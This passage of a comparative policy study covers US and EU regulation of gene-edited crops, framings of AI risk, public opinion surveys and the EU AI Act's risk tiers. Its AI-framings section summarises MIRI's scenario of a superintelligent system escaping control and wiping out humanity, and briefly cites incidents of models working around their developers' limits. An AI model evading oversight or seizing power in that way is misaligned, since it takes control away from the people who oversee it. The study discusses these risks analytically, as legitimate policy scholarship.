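Five farming, environmental and consumer groups sued, and Judge James Donato annulled the rule on 2 December 2024. He rejected their claim that the Plant Protection Act required APHIS to use its power over noxious weeds, because the Act says that the secretary "may" restrict them, but he held that APHIS had to explain its choice. In 2017 APHIS had described at length why its existing rules dealt poorly with engineered weeds. Three years later it wrote that those rules had "functioned well over the years", without answering its earlier criticisms. Donato found this arbitrary and capricious, which is a ground on which American courts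 set aside badly reasoned agency decisions.

The second ground concerned gene editing more directly. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*, the court found that APHIS had failed to analyse conflicting scientific evidence about the exemption for changes that conventional breeding could achieve. The judge did not apply the annulment retroactively, since APHIS had already exempted at least 99 plants. APHIS confirmed that its earlier decisions remained valid.

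Neither ground prevents USDA from issuing a similar rule with better reasons. The judge did not hold that engineered plants are more dangerous than others, or that the law requires a trigger based on technique. In practice, though, the ruling restored a rule that APHIS itself had called inadequate.

The restored rule also does little to control edited crops. The American Society of Plant Biologists argues in its *Policy Update* that the court seemed to believe annulment would bring gene-edited crops back under USDA oversight, although the older rule had never covered them. The society is right about edited plants with no link to a plant pest, though it represents researchers who would benefit from light regulation. The annulment mainly affected developers who insert genes, because they lost the quicker review. The plaintiffs had wanted closer oversight of engineered crops, but the restored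 rule requires no review for many edited ones.

### Repairs and a larger question

Under the older rules, a company must petition for every new "transformation event" (each separate insertion of DNA that it develops into a plant line), even if it puts the same gene into the same crop. In February 2026 APHIS presented plans for an "efficiency rule" under which one clearance would cover later events of the same kind. USDA would also reduce its oversight of products that EPA already regulates. Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026) reports that the White House received the draft for review on 8 June. The draft is an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect before taking public comments.

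APHIS has also narrowed its reviews under the existing rule. It now ends a review for lack of jurisdiction once it finds that an organism is unlikely to pose a greater pest risk than its conventional counterpart. This probably leaves less room for the kind of environmental study that delayed glyphosate-tolerant alfalfa for years. Petitions continue, and *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) describes one that APHIS announced on 9 November.

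These changes would speed up the old procedure without changing what triggers it. USDA's request for information, published on 15 May 2026, goes further. In it, USDA states that decades of reviews have not revealed a materially different set of risks in engineered plants and microorganisms. USDA asks whether there is any material difference in pest risk and, if not, whether APHIS should keep treating engineered organisms separately.

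USDA also asks whether it could regulate modified organisms under part 330, its general rules for plant pests, instead of part 340. Like any other organism, an engineered plant would then need a permit only if it could injure other plants. This rule would be strictly product-based but narrow. An edited crop that became a serious weed might still escape regulation if it didn't injure plants in the way a pest does, a gap that APHIS described in 2017. The request is only a set of questions, and the comment period closed on 30 June.

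The other two agencies have changed less. The Congressional Research Service reports that EPA exempted certain low-risk pesticidal plants and set up a notification process for them, while FDA reaffirmed its voluntary consultations in 2024 guidance on edited plants.

### The European court and the date of a technique

In Europe the question was whether the exemption for mutagenesis covered edited plants. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and eight other groups, worried particularly about herbicide-tolerant varieties, had challenged a French rule that exempted all plants produced by mutagenesis. France's highest administrative court referred the case, C-528/16, to the European Court of Justice.

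Before the Court rules in such a case, an independent adviser called an Advocate General usually proposes an answer. In January 2018 Advocate General Michal Bobek concluded that the exemption covered every form of mutagenesis, old or new, as long as the breeder had not used recombinant DNA molecules or other GM organisms. He reasoned that the legislature could have limited the exemption to techniques already in use but had not. He added that member states were free to regulate mutagenesis themselves.

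The Court disagreed in July 2018, ruling that the exemption did not cover techniques that had appeared, or had mostly been developed, since the directive was adopted in 2001. It read the exemption in light of the preamble, which justified it by the "long safety record" of certain techniques. The newer techniques had no such record, and the judges thought their risks might prove similar to those of inserting foreign genes. They concluded that exempting these techniques would undermine the directive's purpose and the precautionary principle.

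Bobek had the stronger argument about the wording of the exemption, and the Court had the stronger one about the reason given for it. But the ruling made regulation depend on how old a technique was. A breeder could use radiation to cause many random mutations in seeds and stay outside the GM rules, while one who made a single deliberate change needed full authorisation.

### From the ruling to a new regulation

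In November 2019 the Council asked the Commission to study how the ruling affected new techniques. The Commission reported in 2021 that the GM laws were not fit for certain edited plants and their products. It considered the safety requirements disproportionate in some cases and pointed to a problem with enforcement, because no laboratory test can distinguish an edited plant from a natural mutant with identical DNA.

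In July 2023 the Commission proposed a separate law that would exempt plants with no more than 20 genetic changes of specified kinds from most GM rules, even if they tolerated a herbicide. In its 2024 position Parliament wanted to ban patents on the new plants and to label food made from them. According to Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028*, Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 4 December 2025. The agreement kept patents and dropped labels on food from exempt plants, but removed herbicide-tolerant plants from the exempt group.

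The two institutions signed Regulation 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 and applies from 17 July 2028. Until then, the existing GM rules continue to cover edited plants.

### The tests for the two categories

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at chosen places, or cisgenesis, which inserts genetic material from the breeders' gene pool. This pool consists of the plant's own species and any others it can cross with, even if the cross needs laboratory help such as rescuing embryos. The finished plant may not contain DNA from outside this pool, but a laboratory may insert a bacterial gene temporarily if none of it remains.

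A plant made in this way belongs to category 1 if it passes all the tests that apply to it:

| Test | Requirement for category 1 |
|---|---|
| Size of changes made by targeted mutagenesis | Each substitution or insertion involves at most 20 nucleotides; a deletion may be of any size |
| Changes to any one gene by targeted mutagenesis | At most three per protein-coding sequence, not counting introns (stretches that cells cut out before making the protein) and regulatory sequences |
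| Type of change made by cisgenesis | A continuous sequence from the gene pool, inserted or swapped in, or a continuous sequence of the plant's own DNA, inverted or moved |
| Result of cisgenesis | Either the combination of sequences already occurs in the gene pool, or the change interrupts none of the plant's own genes |
| Total number of changes | At most 20 per monoploid genome, meaning a single set of chromosomes |
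| Intended traits | Neither tolerance to herbicides nor production of a known insecticidal substance |

Conventionally bred offspring of category 1 plants also belong to category 1, unless someone edits them again. Every other plant made with the two techniques falls into category 2. A plant that keeps a gene from a species it could not cross with, such as Bt maize, belongs to neither category and stays under the older GM laws.

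The limit on the total number of changes rises with the number of chromosome sets. On a plain reading, a plant with two sets could carry up to 40 changes, and bread wheat, which has six, could carry up to 120. The final law therefore allows more changes than the 2023 proposal did, but it is stricter on traits.

The numerical limits describe what the legislators thought could arise in nature or conventional breeding, not how dangerous a change is. A single changed nucleotide can alter a plant considerably, while a long deletion may have no noticeable effect. The drafters assume that if breeders could have made a plant conventionally, its risks are comparable to those society already accepts. This is reasonable for most plants, but it means any weakness in how Europe checks conventional crops also applies to gene-edited ones.

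The last test, unlike the others, concerns what the plant is for. According to the preamble, badly managed herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique". If so, the same concern applies to a tolerant crop bred by chemical mutagenesis, which remains outside the GM rules. For insecticidal plants, the drafters mention possible harm to pollinators and other useful insects.

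Category 2 plants still need authorisation, traceability and GM labels, and member states can still ban their cultivation, but the regulation relaxes some other requirements. The amount of safety data depends on the plant, authorities may waive monitoring in justified cases, and an authorisation normally becomes permanent at its first renewal. Plants with traits such as drought tolerance or higher yield can qualify for an EFSA opinion in four months instead of six, but not if they also tolerate a herbicide.

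### One barley under both sets of rules

The fungus that causes powdery mildew needs a barley gene called *MLO* to infect the plant. European farmers have long grown resistant varieties with natural or induced mutations in this gene. A breeder could use CRISPR to delete five nucleotides from *MLO* in a high-yielding barley and then breed out the gene for the cutting enzyme.

Under the rules that apply until July 2028, the barley counts as a GM plant because CRISPR is newer than the 2001 directive. The breeder needs consent for a field trial, then a full safety dossier, an opinion from EFSA and approval through a vote by member states. The breeder must also supply a method for detecting the barley, which may be impossible if a natural mutant has the same deletion. If the EU approves the barley, food made from it must carry a GM label, and national governments can still ban its cultivation.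 Barley with the same deletion produced by radiation is exempt from all these requirements.

Under the new rules, the breeder asks the authority in the country where the field trial will take place to verify that the barley belongs to category 1. The request contains the DNA sequence, evidence that no foreign material remains, and a scientifically supported declaration that the intended traits are not on the excluded list. The breeder must also disclose any known patents. The barley qualifies because it has only one deletion, well under the limits, and fungus resistance is not an excluded trait.

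The authority has 30 working days to write its report, and the Commission and other governments then have 20 days to object. If nobody objects, the authority issues its decision within ten working days, so the process takes about eleven weeks. After an objection, the Commission consults EFSA and has 45 working days to prepare a decision. A breeder who plans no field trial in the EU applies to EFSA instead.

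The barley then counts as conventional for most purposes. Seed bags must carry the label "NGT-1" and an identification number, and the barley appears in a public database. Beer and bread made from it need no GM label. Organic farmers may not use it, though accidental traces in their crops do not break the organic rules.

If the breeder had instead changed a single nucleotide to make the barley tolerate a herbicide, the plant would fall into category 2 and need authorisation. If the breeder had left a bacterial gene in it, the older GM laws would apply in full.

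### What supporters and opponents see in it

The preamble to the 1990 directive focused on organisms that might spread irreversibly across frontiers, while the 2026 preamble describes plants that resist disease and drought, need less water and fertiliser, and contribute to Europe's "strategic autonomy". The European Parliament illustrated its press release, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), with a photograph of a parched German maize field. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) lists low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize as examples of plants available or well advanced outside the EU.

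European farm organisations share this view. Copa and Cogeca, which represent farmers and agricultural co-operatives, called the vote a "landmark decision", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. Most European farmers have never grown the plants in question, but the organisations' support matters politically because few farmers had a stake in GM crops in the 1990s.

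American supporters talk more about efficiency and competition. In *USDA Request for Information on Modified Organisms*, the Agriculture Biotechnology Alliance welcomes "risk-proportionate deregulation" on behalf of growers, seed companies and developers. Both the Trump administration in 2019 and the Biden administration in 2022 ordered agencies to modernise their biotechnology rules, so support for reform crossed party lines.

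Opponents often talk about ownership as well as safety. Jim Goodman of the National Family Farm Coalition, quoted in Organic & Non-GMO Insights' *Victory! Federal Court Strikes Down Lax GMO Rules* (2024), warned that the seed market would be unfair to farmers if the agrochemical industry could decide whether to approve its own patented products. Some of the plaintiffs' members were organic or non-GM farmers who expected to pay more for seed or for keeping engineered pollen out. Judge Donato accepted these costs as a real injury when he allowed the case to proceed.

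Campaigners in Europe usually call edited plants "new GMOs", which puts them in the same class as the crops that Europeans already rejected. Breeders, by contrast, worried that patents would stop them from using each other's plants. The regulation provides for disclosure, an expert group and voluntary licensing, all weaker than the ban on patents that Parliament had wanted.

Some critics objected less to the technology than to the loss of information about it. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American consumer group, said most engineered and edited plants would "escape any oversight" under the SECURE rule. The National Grain and Feed Association wanted more transparency because it feared disruption to trade. An exporter may be content with edited maize but still need to know which shipments contain it, because the buyer's government may regulate it.

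As in the earlier dispute over GM crops, the two sides often address different questions. Supporters compare an edited plant with a conventional one, while opponents compare farming with and without patented edited seed. A law now supports Europe's vision of edited crops as a remedy for drought and pesticide use, but that vision is too recent to count as a stable imaginary.

### Whether the old rules were locked in

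The American case comes closer to lock-in. USDA had regulated engineered plants separately on the grounds that they posed a distinct risk. By 2026 it had conceded that it saw no such risk, but the 1987 rule was still in force because each replacement had failed. Hardly anyone defended the rule on its merits. Developers found it slow, and the groups that sued wanted a broader one that covered weeds.

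Switching was difficult largely because of the rulemaking procedure. Each proposal added to a public record that later officials had to answer, and the analysis that APHIS published in 2017 helped defeat the rule it issued in 2020. In Pierson's usual examples, people invest in an arrangement and then defend it. The rulemaking record worked differently, but it also made a once-plausible alternative harder to reach. Disagreement added to the difficulty, since a reform that satisfied developers tended to alarm the groups that wanted more oversight.

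Framing explains little of this persistence, because the dominant American framing favoured product-based rules and was too weak to remove one that contradicted it.

In Europe the old law had defenders, including organic growers, environmental groups and some national governments, so its survival up to 2026 is weaker evidence of lock-in. The ten years between the court ruling and the date of application partly reflect the number of institutions that had to agree. England is a rough comparison. It had inherited the same GM law, left the EU in 2020 and passed an act to exempt many edited plants in 2023. Fewer bodies could block the change there, although the British government also wanted to show that leaving had been worthwhile.

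Several things made the European reform possible. Because gene edits are hard to detect, even cautious officials had a reason to doubt the old rule. Farm organisations wanted the new plants, and sceptics won concessions on herbicides, organic farming and seed labels. Most importantly, legislators could ease the rules for edited plants without reopening the argument over older GM crops. The Council had asked the Commission to study only the new techniques, so when the regulation's preamble says there is "no indication" that the rules for plants with foreign genes need to change, it is not reporting the result of a search for one. Jasanoff attributes this kind of omission to framing, since the definition of the problem left the older crops out of the inquiry.

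Political scientists call this kind of reform "layering" because legislators add a new rule while leaving the old one in place. It changes some of the five features of regulatory form more than others.

| Feature | Older GM rules | Category 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The technique, with older forms of mutagenesis exempt | The technique, followed by tests of the changes and the trait |
| Timing | Before field trials and sale | One check before the first trial or sale |
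| Burden of proof | Developer shows safety | Developer shows equivalence to conventional plants |
| Grounds | Health and environment, other legitimate factors, and social or economic reasons for national bans | Only the listed criteria |
| Decision-maker | Usually the Commission, after a vote that needs a qualified majority | A national authority, or the Commission after a committee opinion that does not bind it |

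The largest change is in the last row. For category 1 plants, governments lose the power to stall an application by withholding a qualified majority and the right under the GM rules to ban their cultivation.

Europe has kept its trigger for regulation, though, and officials still begin by asking how a plant was made. The Commission can update the criteria for category 1 without a new law, but only to reflect evidence about what nature and conventional breeding can produce, so it cannot admit a plant that keeps a bacterial gene. The American idea of moving engineered organisms into the general plant-pest rules would be a bigger change, because the technique used would no longer trigger regulation at all.

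## The competing pictures of AI

The companies that developed GM crops told governments that the technology was familiar and safe. Some AI developers have been much less reassuring. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even leaders of companies building the most advanced models want a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks it would give China an advantage. Some critics regard both positions as a distraction from the harm AI is already doing.

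These disagreements reflect three framings. In the catastrophe framing, the main problem is that AI could cause large-scale or irreversible harm, up to human extinction. In the productive-force framing, AI is mainly a source of growth and national power, which regulation may hold back. The present-harms framing concerns discrimination, surveillance and other harms that are already occurring.

### Three texts and the rules that would follow

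Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one text from each camp on four dimensions: the future the writers want, their view of the present social order, the role they give science and technology, and how much control they think people still have over AI.

*The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, represents the catastrophe framing. MIRI argues that the leading companies are deliberately building systems that pursue goals, because these are economically useful. It argues that a system that surpassed human intelligence could do its own research and improve itself beyond anyone's control. MIRI expects the system's goals to conflict with human well-being, since keeping people around is unlikely to be the most efficient way to achieve other goals. The system would then "disempower and wipe out humanity",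 either directly or as a side effect. MIRI thinks competition is driving developers towards this point, so it wants governments to create an international "off switch" that could halt development.

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, presents AI as a productive force. He writes that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that only technology can provide growth without limit. In his view, AI multiplies human intelligence and so helps with problems such as disease and poverty. He sees the danger as stagnation, which he blames on fear and overregulation, and he wants officials to leave entrepreneurs free to build. Andreessen writes mainly about markets, while governments also appeal to national power. A 2025 presidential order, for example, said that the United States must "act decisively to retain global leadership" in AI.

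For the present-harms framing, Oldenburg and Papyshev used the research philosophy that the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published in 2022. DAIR, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, expects AI to reproduce existing inequalities unless the people it affects gain power over it. It wants research to serve communities rather than markets. Researchers would pay community members to help choose the problem, design the study and publish the results. Community members could also refuse a harmful system, even if engineers knew how to build it.

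Some entries in the following table are inferences, because none of these texts is a draft law and DAIR's is mainly about how to do research.

| Feature | Catastrophe framing | Productive-force framing | Present-harms framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model's abilities, or the amount of calculation that went into training it | An injury, or a breach of existing law | Use of a system on people, for instance in policing or lending |
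| Timing | Before training or release | After harm occurs | Before use and throughout it |
| Burden of proof | Developer shows safety | Regulator or injured person shows harm | Developer or user shows that the system is fair |
| Grounds | Large-scale or irreversible harm | Proven harm, weighed against growth and national power | Discrimination, surveillance, working conditions and lack of consent |
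| Decision-maker | International body, or national experts | Markets and courts | Affected communities, with regulators to enforce their decisions |

Some of these entries follow from their framing more firmly than others. The catastrophe framing largely settles the timing, since lawsuits cannot remedy human extinction and rules would have to apply before any harm occurs. It does not settle what should trigger those rules. A government that feared catastrophe could set a compute threshold, which applies rules based on the amount of calculation used in training, test models for dangerous abilities, or restrict all advanced research. The present-harms framing points more clearly to a trigger based on use, since the same model may be harmless in a video game and harmful in a police station.

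The productive-force framing shapes how countries govern AI less than Andreessen's manifesto suggests. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe Brazil, Russia and China as treating AI mainly as a means to modernisation or national strength. Yet Brazil relies on public-private partnerships, Russia regulates lightly and China plans centrally. These differences count against a simple version of the selection claim. Andreessen opposes regulation because he trusts markets, but a government can see AI as a source of growth without sharing that trust.

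### Whether the future is fixed

Oldenburg and Papyshev found that all three texts present the future as largely fixed unless society adopts the writers' own remedy. MIRI considers catastrophe almost certain without a halt. Andreessen expects prosperity as long as governments leave markets alone, and DAIR expects inequality to deepen without organised resistance. All three describe the present as a critical juncture when only a radical choice will suffice. Oldenburg and Papyshev worry that this framing crowds out more ordinary policies, such as monitoring AI systems in use and adjusting the rules as problems appear.

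This finding is less damaging than it sounds, because MIRI and DAIR are describing what will happen if nobody acts, as almost every safety warning does. The complaint about remedies is more persuasive, because the three texts contain little about the many policies between a global halt and no regulation. But Oldenburg and Papyshev chose only one text for each camp, and all three are manifestos, which are meant to persuade. More moderate people in each camp might accept a wider range of policies.

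They also look for the same assumptions in government policy. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a compute threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), which they interpret as equating scale with danger. But they say they do not know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other channel, and suggest interviews to find out. Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, makes the stronger claim that narratives are central drivers of AI law across countries. Proving this for a particular law would take evidence about the people who drafted it.

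### Catastrophe as a factual claim

Studying AI catastrophe as a narrative can help explain why people find the idea persuasive, but it cannot show whether catastrophe is likely. MIRI makes claims about how AI systems will behave, and evidence can count for or against those claims.

AI developers' warnings about AI deserve more weight than a seed company's assurance that its seed is safe. The seed company loses nothing by giving that assurance, whereas a slowdown in AI would delay the developers' own products. Developers' staff also see new models before anyone else does. A developer may still exaggerate the power of its product in order to impress investors, or may want rules that burden smaller rivals.

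Incidents in which models work around their developers' limits are more direct evidence. They support one step in MIRI's argument, that systems trained to achieve goals may pursue them in ways nobody intended. They are weaker evidence for the later steps, because a model that evades a restriction today may still be far from being able to overpower the people who run it. How worrying these incidents are depends on whether control of the models improves as fast as their abilities.

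Biologists set a precedent for scientists raising the alarm about their own work when they warned about genetic engineering in the 1970s. The NIH relaxed its guidelines as researchers learned more about the risks. With AI, concern has so far grown. Ortutay and Sanders write that the risk of models evading human control, once science fiction, has become more pressing. The biologists' experience shows that an early warning can turn out to be excessive, but it gives no reason to assume that the warning about AI will.

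Oldenburg and Papyshev would rather judge policies by their observable outcomes than by speculative scenarios. This is sensible for problems such as lending discrimination, where officials can measure the harm and then correct the rule. It works badly for irreversible harm, because the outcome that would justify a restriction is the one the restriction should prevent. Even under the weak version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, governments may not use uncertainty as a reason to wait in such cases. Their approach therefore suits the present-harms framing better than the catastrophe framing, although they present it as an alternative to all three framings.

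### What four governments promised

Governments have also framed AI in their own documents. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) analysed 14 strategy papers, speeches and similar documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, dating from 2017 to 2021. All four governments described AI in much the same way, as an unstoppable revolution in which countries that fell behind would lose wealth and security. The German government warned in one strategy that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". The governments also argued that because the future was uncertain, the nation needed leaders to guide it. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this fits poorly with the claim that AI is unstoppable, which would leave leaders little to decide.

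The four governments differed more in what they hoped AI would do:

- Germany emphasised manufacturing, along with self-determination and other values from its constitution.
- France wanted AI to serve humanity in areas such as medicine and clean transport, and President Macron warned against technology becoming a means of control.
- The United States under President Trump promised a free-market approach that would remove barriers to innovation and help American workers.
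- China described AI as a tool for social order, which could forecast threats to stability and help the state respond to them.

The German and American papers fit quite well with Jasanoff's contrast between German reasoning from principle and American reliance on the market. But a national strategy is written partly to win support for a new technology, so a government has good reason to connect that technology with values its citizens already hold. The resemblance shows which arguments officials expected to be popular, and these may differ from the ones that guided their decisions.

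Bareis and Katzenbach also argue that these visions can lock a country into pursuing them. Once a government has promised great benefits and paid laboratories and companies to deliver them, politicians risk their reputations if the benefits fail to appear, so what began as an option becomes a requirement. Expectations play a similar role in Pierson's account.

Bareis and Katzenbach are more cautious than Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary of them suggests. They write that path dependence "might even lead to lock-in effects down the road", and they expect resistance and unforeseen obstacles, from patent disputes to the fall of governments. They also note that governments can revise or abandon their strategies, and that American policy changed substantially after the 2016 election. The Biden administration nevertheless kept the language of technological leadership. This is some evidence that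 the productive-force framing lasts, but Bareis and Katzenbach studied the start of these policies, before lock-in had much time to develop.

### Disagreement over the draft AI Act

Bakiner's 2023 study, summarised by Oldenburg and Papyshev, analysed 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act. Companies and other groups disagreed about what AI is and how it relates to society, whether law can or should guide technology, and how far legislators should intervene in scientific debates. Different types of group framed their concerns differently, and many respondents disagreed with the lawmakers about what AI's characteristics implied for regulation.

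One dispute was over how to define AI. According to Tech Monitor, the EU's draft law covered machine learning, systems built on logic and stored knowledge, and a range of statistical methods. Huawei and IBM asked for a narrower definition, which would have kept more software outside the law, so their view of what AI is also served their commercial interests. Lawyers and academics criticised the draft definition too, because they thought it was too technical and likely to become outdated quickly. The EU had already had this problem with its exemption for mutagenesis in crops.

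People who respond to a consultation are usually organised and have something at stake, so the 302 responses do not represent European opinion. They do show that Europe had no agreed picture of AI when it began to legislate. This is common according to *Future imaginaries in the making and governing of digital technology* (Mager and Katzenbach, 2021), which describes imaginaries of digital technology as multiple and contested.

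### Public opinion in the United States and Europe

In the 1990s, Americans were much more supportive of GM food than Europeans. Americans show no such enthusiasm for AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys and finds more negative than positive views in every one. It also finds that wording matters, since many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In one of the surveys, by the Pew Research Center, 37 per cent did.

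Other American surveys give similar results. They include Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, and Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*.

| Survey | What people judged | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in Roser's comparison | Whether they are more concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% |
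| Pew Research Center | AI's effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% |
| Pew Research Center | AI's effect on them personally over 20 years | 31% | 23% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's effect on the United States over a decade | 42% | 17% |
| Ipsos | AI's effect on society today | 35% | 10% |

Americans are less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society, so personal experience with AI products probably does not explain most of their pessimism.

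*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll that comes closer to the three framings. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults in September 2026. It found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

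Many Americans evidently hold more than one framing, and some of their concerns do not fit neatly into any one of them. A person who wants AI under human control may fear extinction, or may want a human to review a benefits decision. Losing a job to AI is partly a present harm and partly a prediction. It is not prominent in any of the three manifestos, although protecting workers is one of the public's highest priorities.

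Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought development was too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans call the risks very serious. A change of government could therefore change how the government frames those risks, even though majorities in both parties want development to slow.

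People in many other countries feel more positive about AI. Positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). But people in wealthy countries where daily AI use is common tended to be more fearful about the future. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

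These surveys do not allow a precise comparison between Americans and EU citizens, and a European average can hide large differences between countries, as it did with GM food. But they give no sign that Americans are more enthusiastic this time. If American regulation of AI turns out lighter than Europe's, public enthusiasm would not explain it. The Annenberg survey found that 65 per cent of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. American policy also differed from public opinion for years on labels for GM food.

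### All three framings on both sides of the Atlantic

Each of the three texts Oldenburg and Papyshev discuss comes from an American author or an organisation founded in the United States. American policy has also drawn on more than one of these framings. Biden's compute threshold fits the catastrophe framing, while Trump's 2025 order fits the productive-force framing.

European documents are just as mixed. *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026) finds a "dual imaginary" of promise and risk in EU texts from 2019 to 2025. The preamble to the AI Act describes AI's benefits across "the entire spectrum of industries" in one recital and its possible harm to public interests and fundamental rights in the next. In 2025 the European Commission published an action plan that placed Europe in an "AI race" with China and the United States. A voluntary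 code of practice from the same year covers systemic risks from general-purpose AI models, a category that overlaps with the catastrophe framing. Britain's AI Security Institute studies catastrophic risks alongside misuse and bias.

Oleart and Flores Moleón think the EU has adopted Silicon Valley's habit of treating social problems as technical ones, and that large companies have gained too much influence over the rules. Their evidence of mixed framings holds even if one rejects that criticism, so it would be misleading to say that Europe frames AI as a danger and the United States as an opportunity.

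A defender of the framing account could reply that one framing may still dominate in each place. The French and German strategies of 2018 provide some of the earlier, separate evidence this argument needs, since both governments emphasised ethics and human freedom three years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. But Germany's warning about the fast and the slow also dates from 2018. If the EU had left AI largely unregulated, a historian could have cited that warning as the framing behind the decision.

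## The European Union's AI Act

Most governments responded to AI with ethics guidelines and recommendations, while the EU opted for binding rules, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. The EU had also started with guidelines. In 2019, an expert group set up by the Commission published principles for "trustworthy AI", which covered human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The Commission proposed a law, the AI Act, in April 2021.

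The Act took three years to pass. According to European Sources Online, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament endorsed its own on 14 June 2023. Negotiators reached an informal agreement in December 2023, and the two institutions signed the Act on 13 June 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to take effect in stages until August 2027.

### A law modelled on product safety

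The Act works much like the EU's laws on lifts, toys and medical devices. In that system, legislators write general safety requirements, and private standards organisations turn them into technical specifications. A manufacturer that follows the official standards gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the product meets the requirements unless they find otherwise. For some riskier products, the manufacturer must also hire a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check such products. The manufacturer then adds a CE mark and can sell the product in every member state. National inspectors can order a product off the market if it proves dangerous.

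This model had practical advantages. The treaties give the EU broad power to harmonise rules for the single market, but no comparable power to legislate on fundamental rights in general. Manufacturers were also putting AI into machines and medical devices that already went through these checks. Separate national AI laws would have created the kind of patchwork that worried the drafters of the 1990 crop directive. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act* argues that the Act's main effect is probably to displace national regulation of AI. In that respect, AI law has moved in the opposite direction from crop law, which since 2015 has let each country ban planting on its territory.

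None of these reasons depends on a particular view of AI. The EU has regulated products in roughly this way since the 1980s, so officials already had this approach before they decided what worried them about AI.

The model suits some risks better than others. Engineers can specify how quickly a lift must stop, but they have no agreed way to specify how far a hiring tool may favour one group of applicants over another, because that depends on what people consider fair.

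### The tiers

The Act sorts AI by risk, and the duties depend on the tier.

| Tier | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring, harmful manipulation, inferring employees' emotions at work | Ban on sale and use, with some exceptions |
| High-risk uses | Safety components of regulated products; listed uses in education, employment, credit, policing, migration and the courts | Requirements before sale and monitoring afterwards |
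| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes and other synthetic content | Companies must tell people or mark the content |
| Everything else | Spam filters, most video games | Almost no specific duties |

The tiers can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers is a high-risk system, and it must also tell applicants that they are talking to a machine.

### A hiring tool from classification to monitoring

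Suppose a company sells software that scores applicants' CVs against a job description and gives the recruiter a ranked list. Under the Act, the company is the provider, and an employer that uses the software is a deployer.

The provider first has to determine whether the software is an AI system. The Act defines one as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A model trained on past hiring decisions meets this definition, but a formula that adds up points for qualifications under rules written entirely by people probably does not, even if both rank applicants the same way.

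The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, and Ropes & Gray's *Computer says you're hired, fired, promoted* quotes wording that mentions filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of draft examples, classes a ranking tool like this one as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to recruiters' decisions, even though recruiters can override it.

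Software that falls within a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. But under the European Commission's *Article 6*, this exception never applies to software that profiles people, such as a tool that scores individual applicants. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning and register the system.

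The Commission's examples show how much depends on the purpose:

| What the software does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Ranks candidates for a recruiter | High-risk |
| Ranks candidates, or suggests vacancies for them, for an employment agency's caseworkers | High-risk |
| Ranks vacancies for a job seeker, who alone sees the results | Outside the listed use |
| Schedules interviews | Within the listed use but exempt |
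| Checks a lawyer's bar membership | Within the listed use but exempt |

The agency's tool and the job seeker's tool could run on the same model and compare the same CVs with the same vacancies. The European Commission treats them differently because only the agency's tool helps someone else decide the applicant's prospects. Under EU crop law, by contrast, a seed company cannot take a GM maize out of the GM rules by selling it for a different purpose, because those rules depend on the technique used to create it.

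Ojanen's *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* describes a guiding principle of EU technology law, that legislation should address the effects or functions of technologies and not favour any one of them. The AI Act departs from this principle in its definition of AI, which concerns how software works, but follows it once a system qualifies as AI. Almost every modern system meets the definition, so the Act classifies systems mostly by their intended use.

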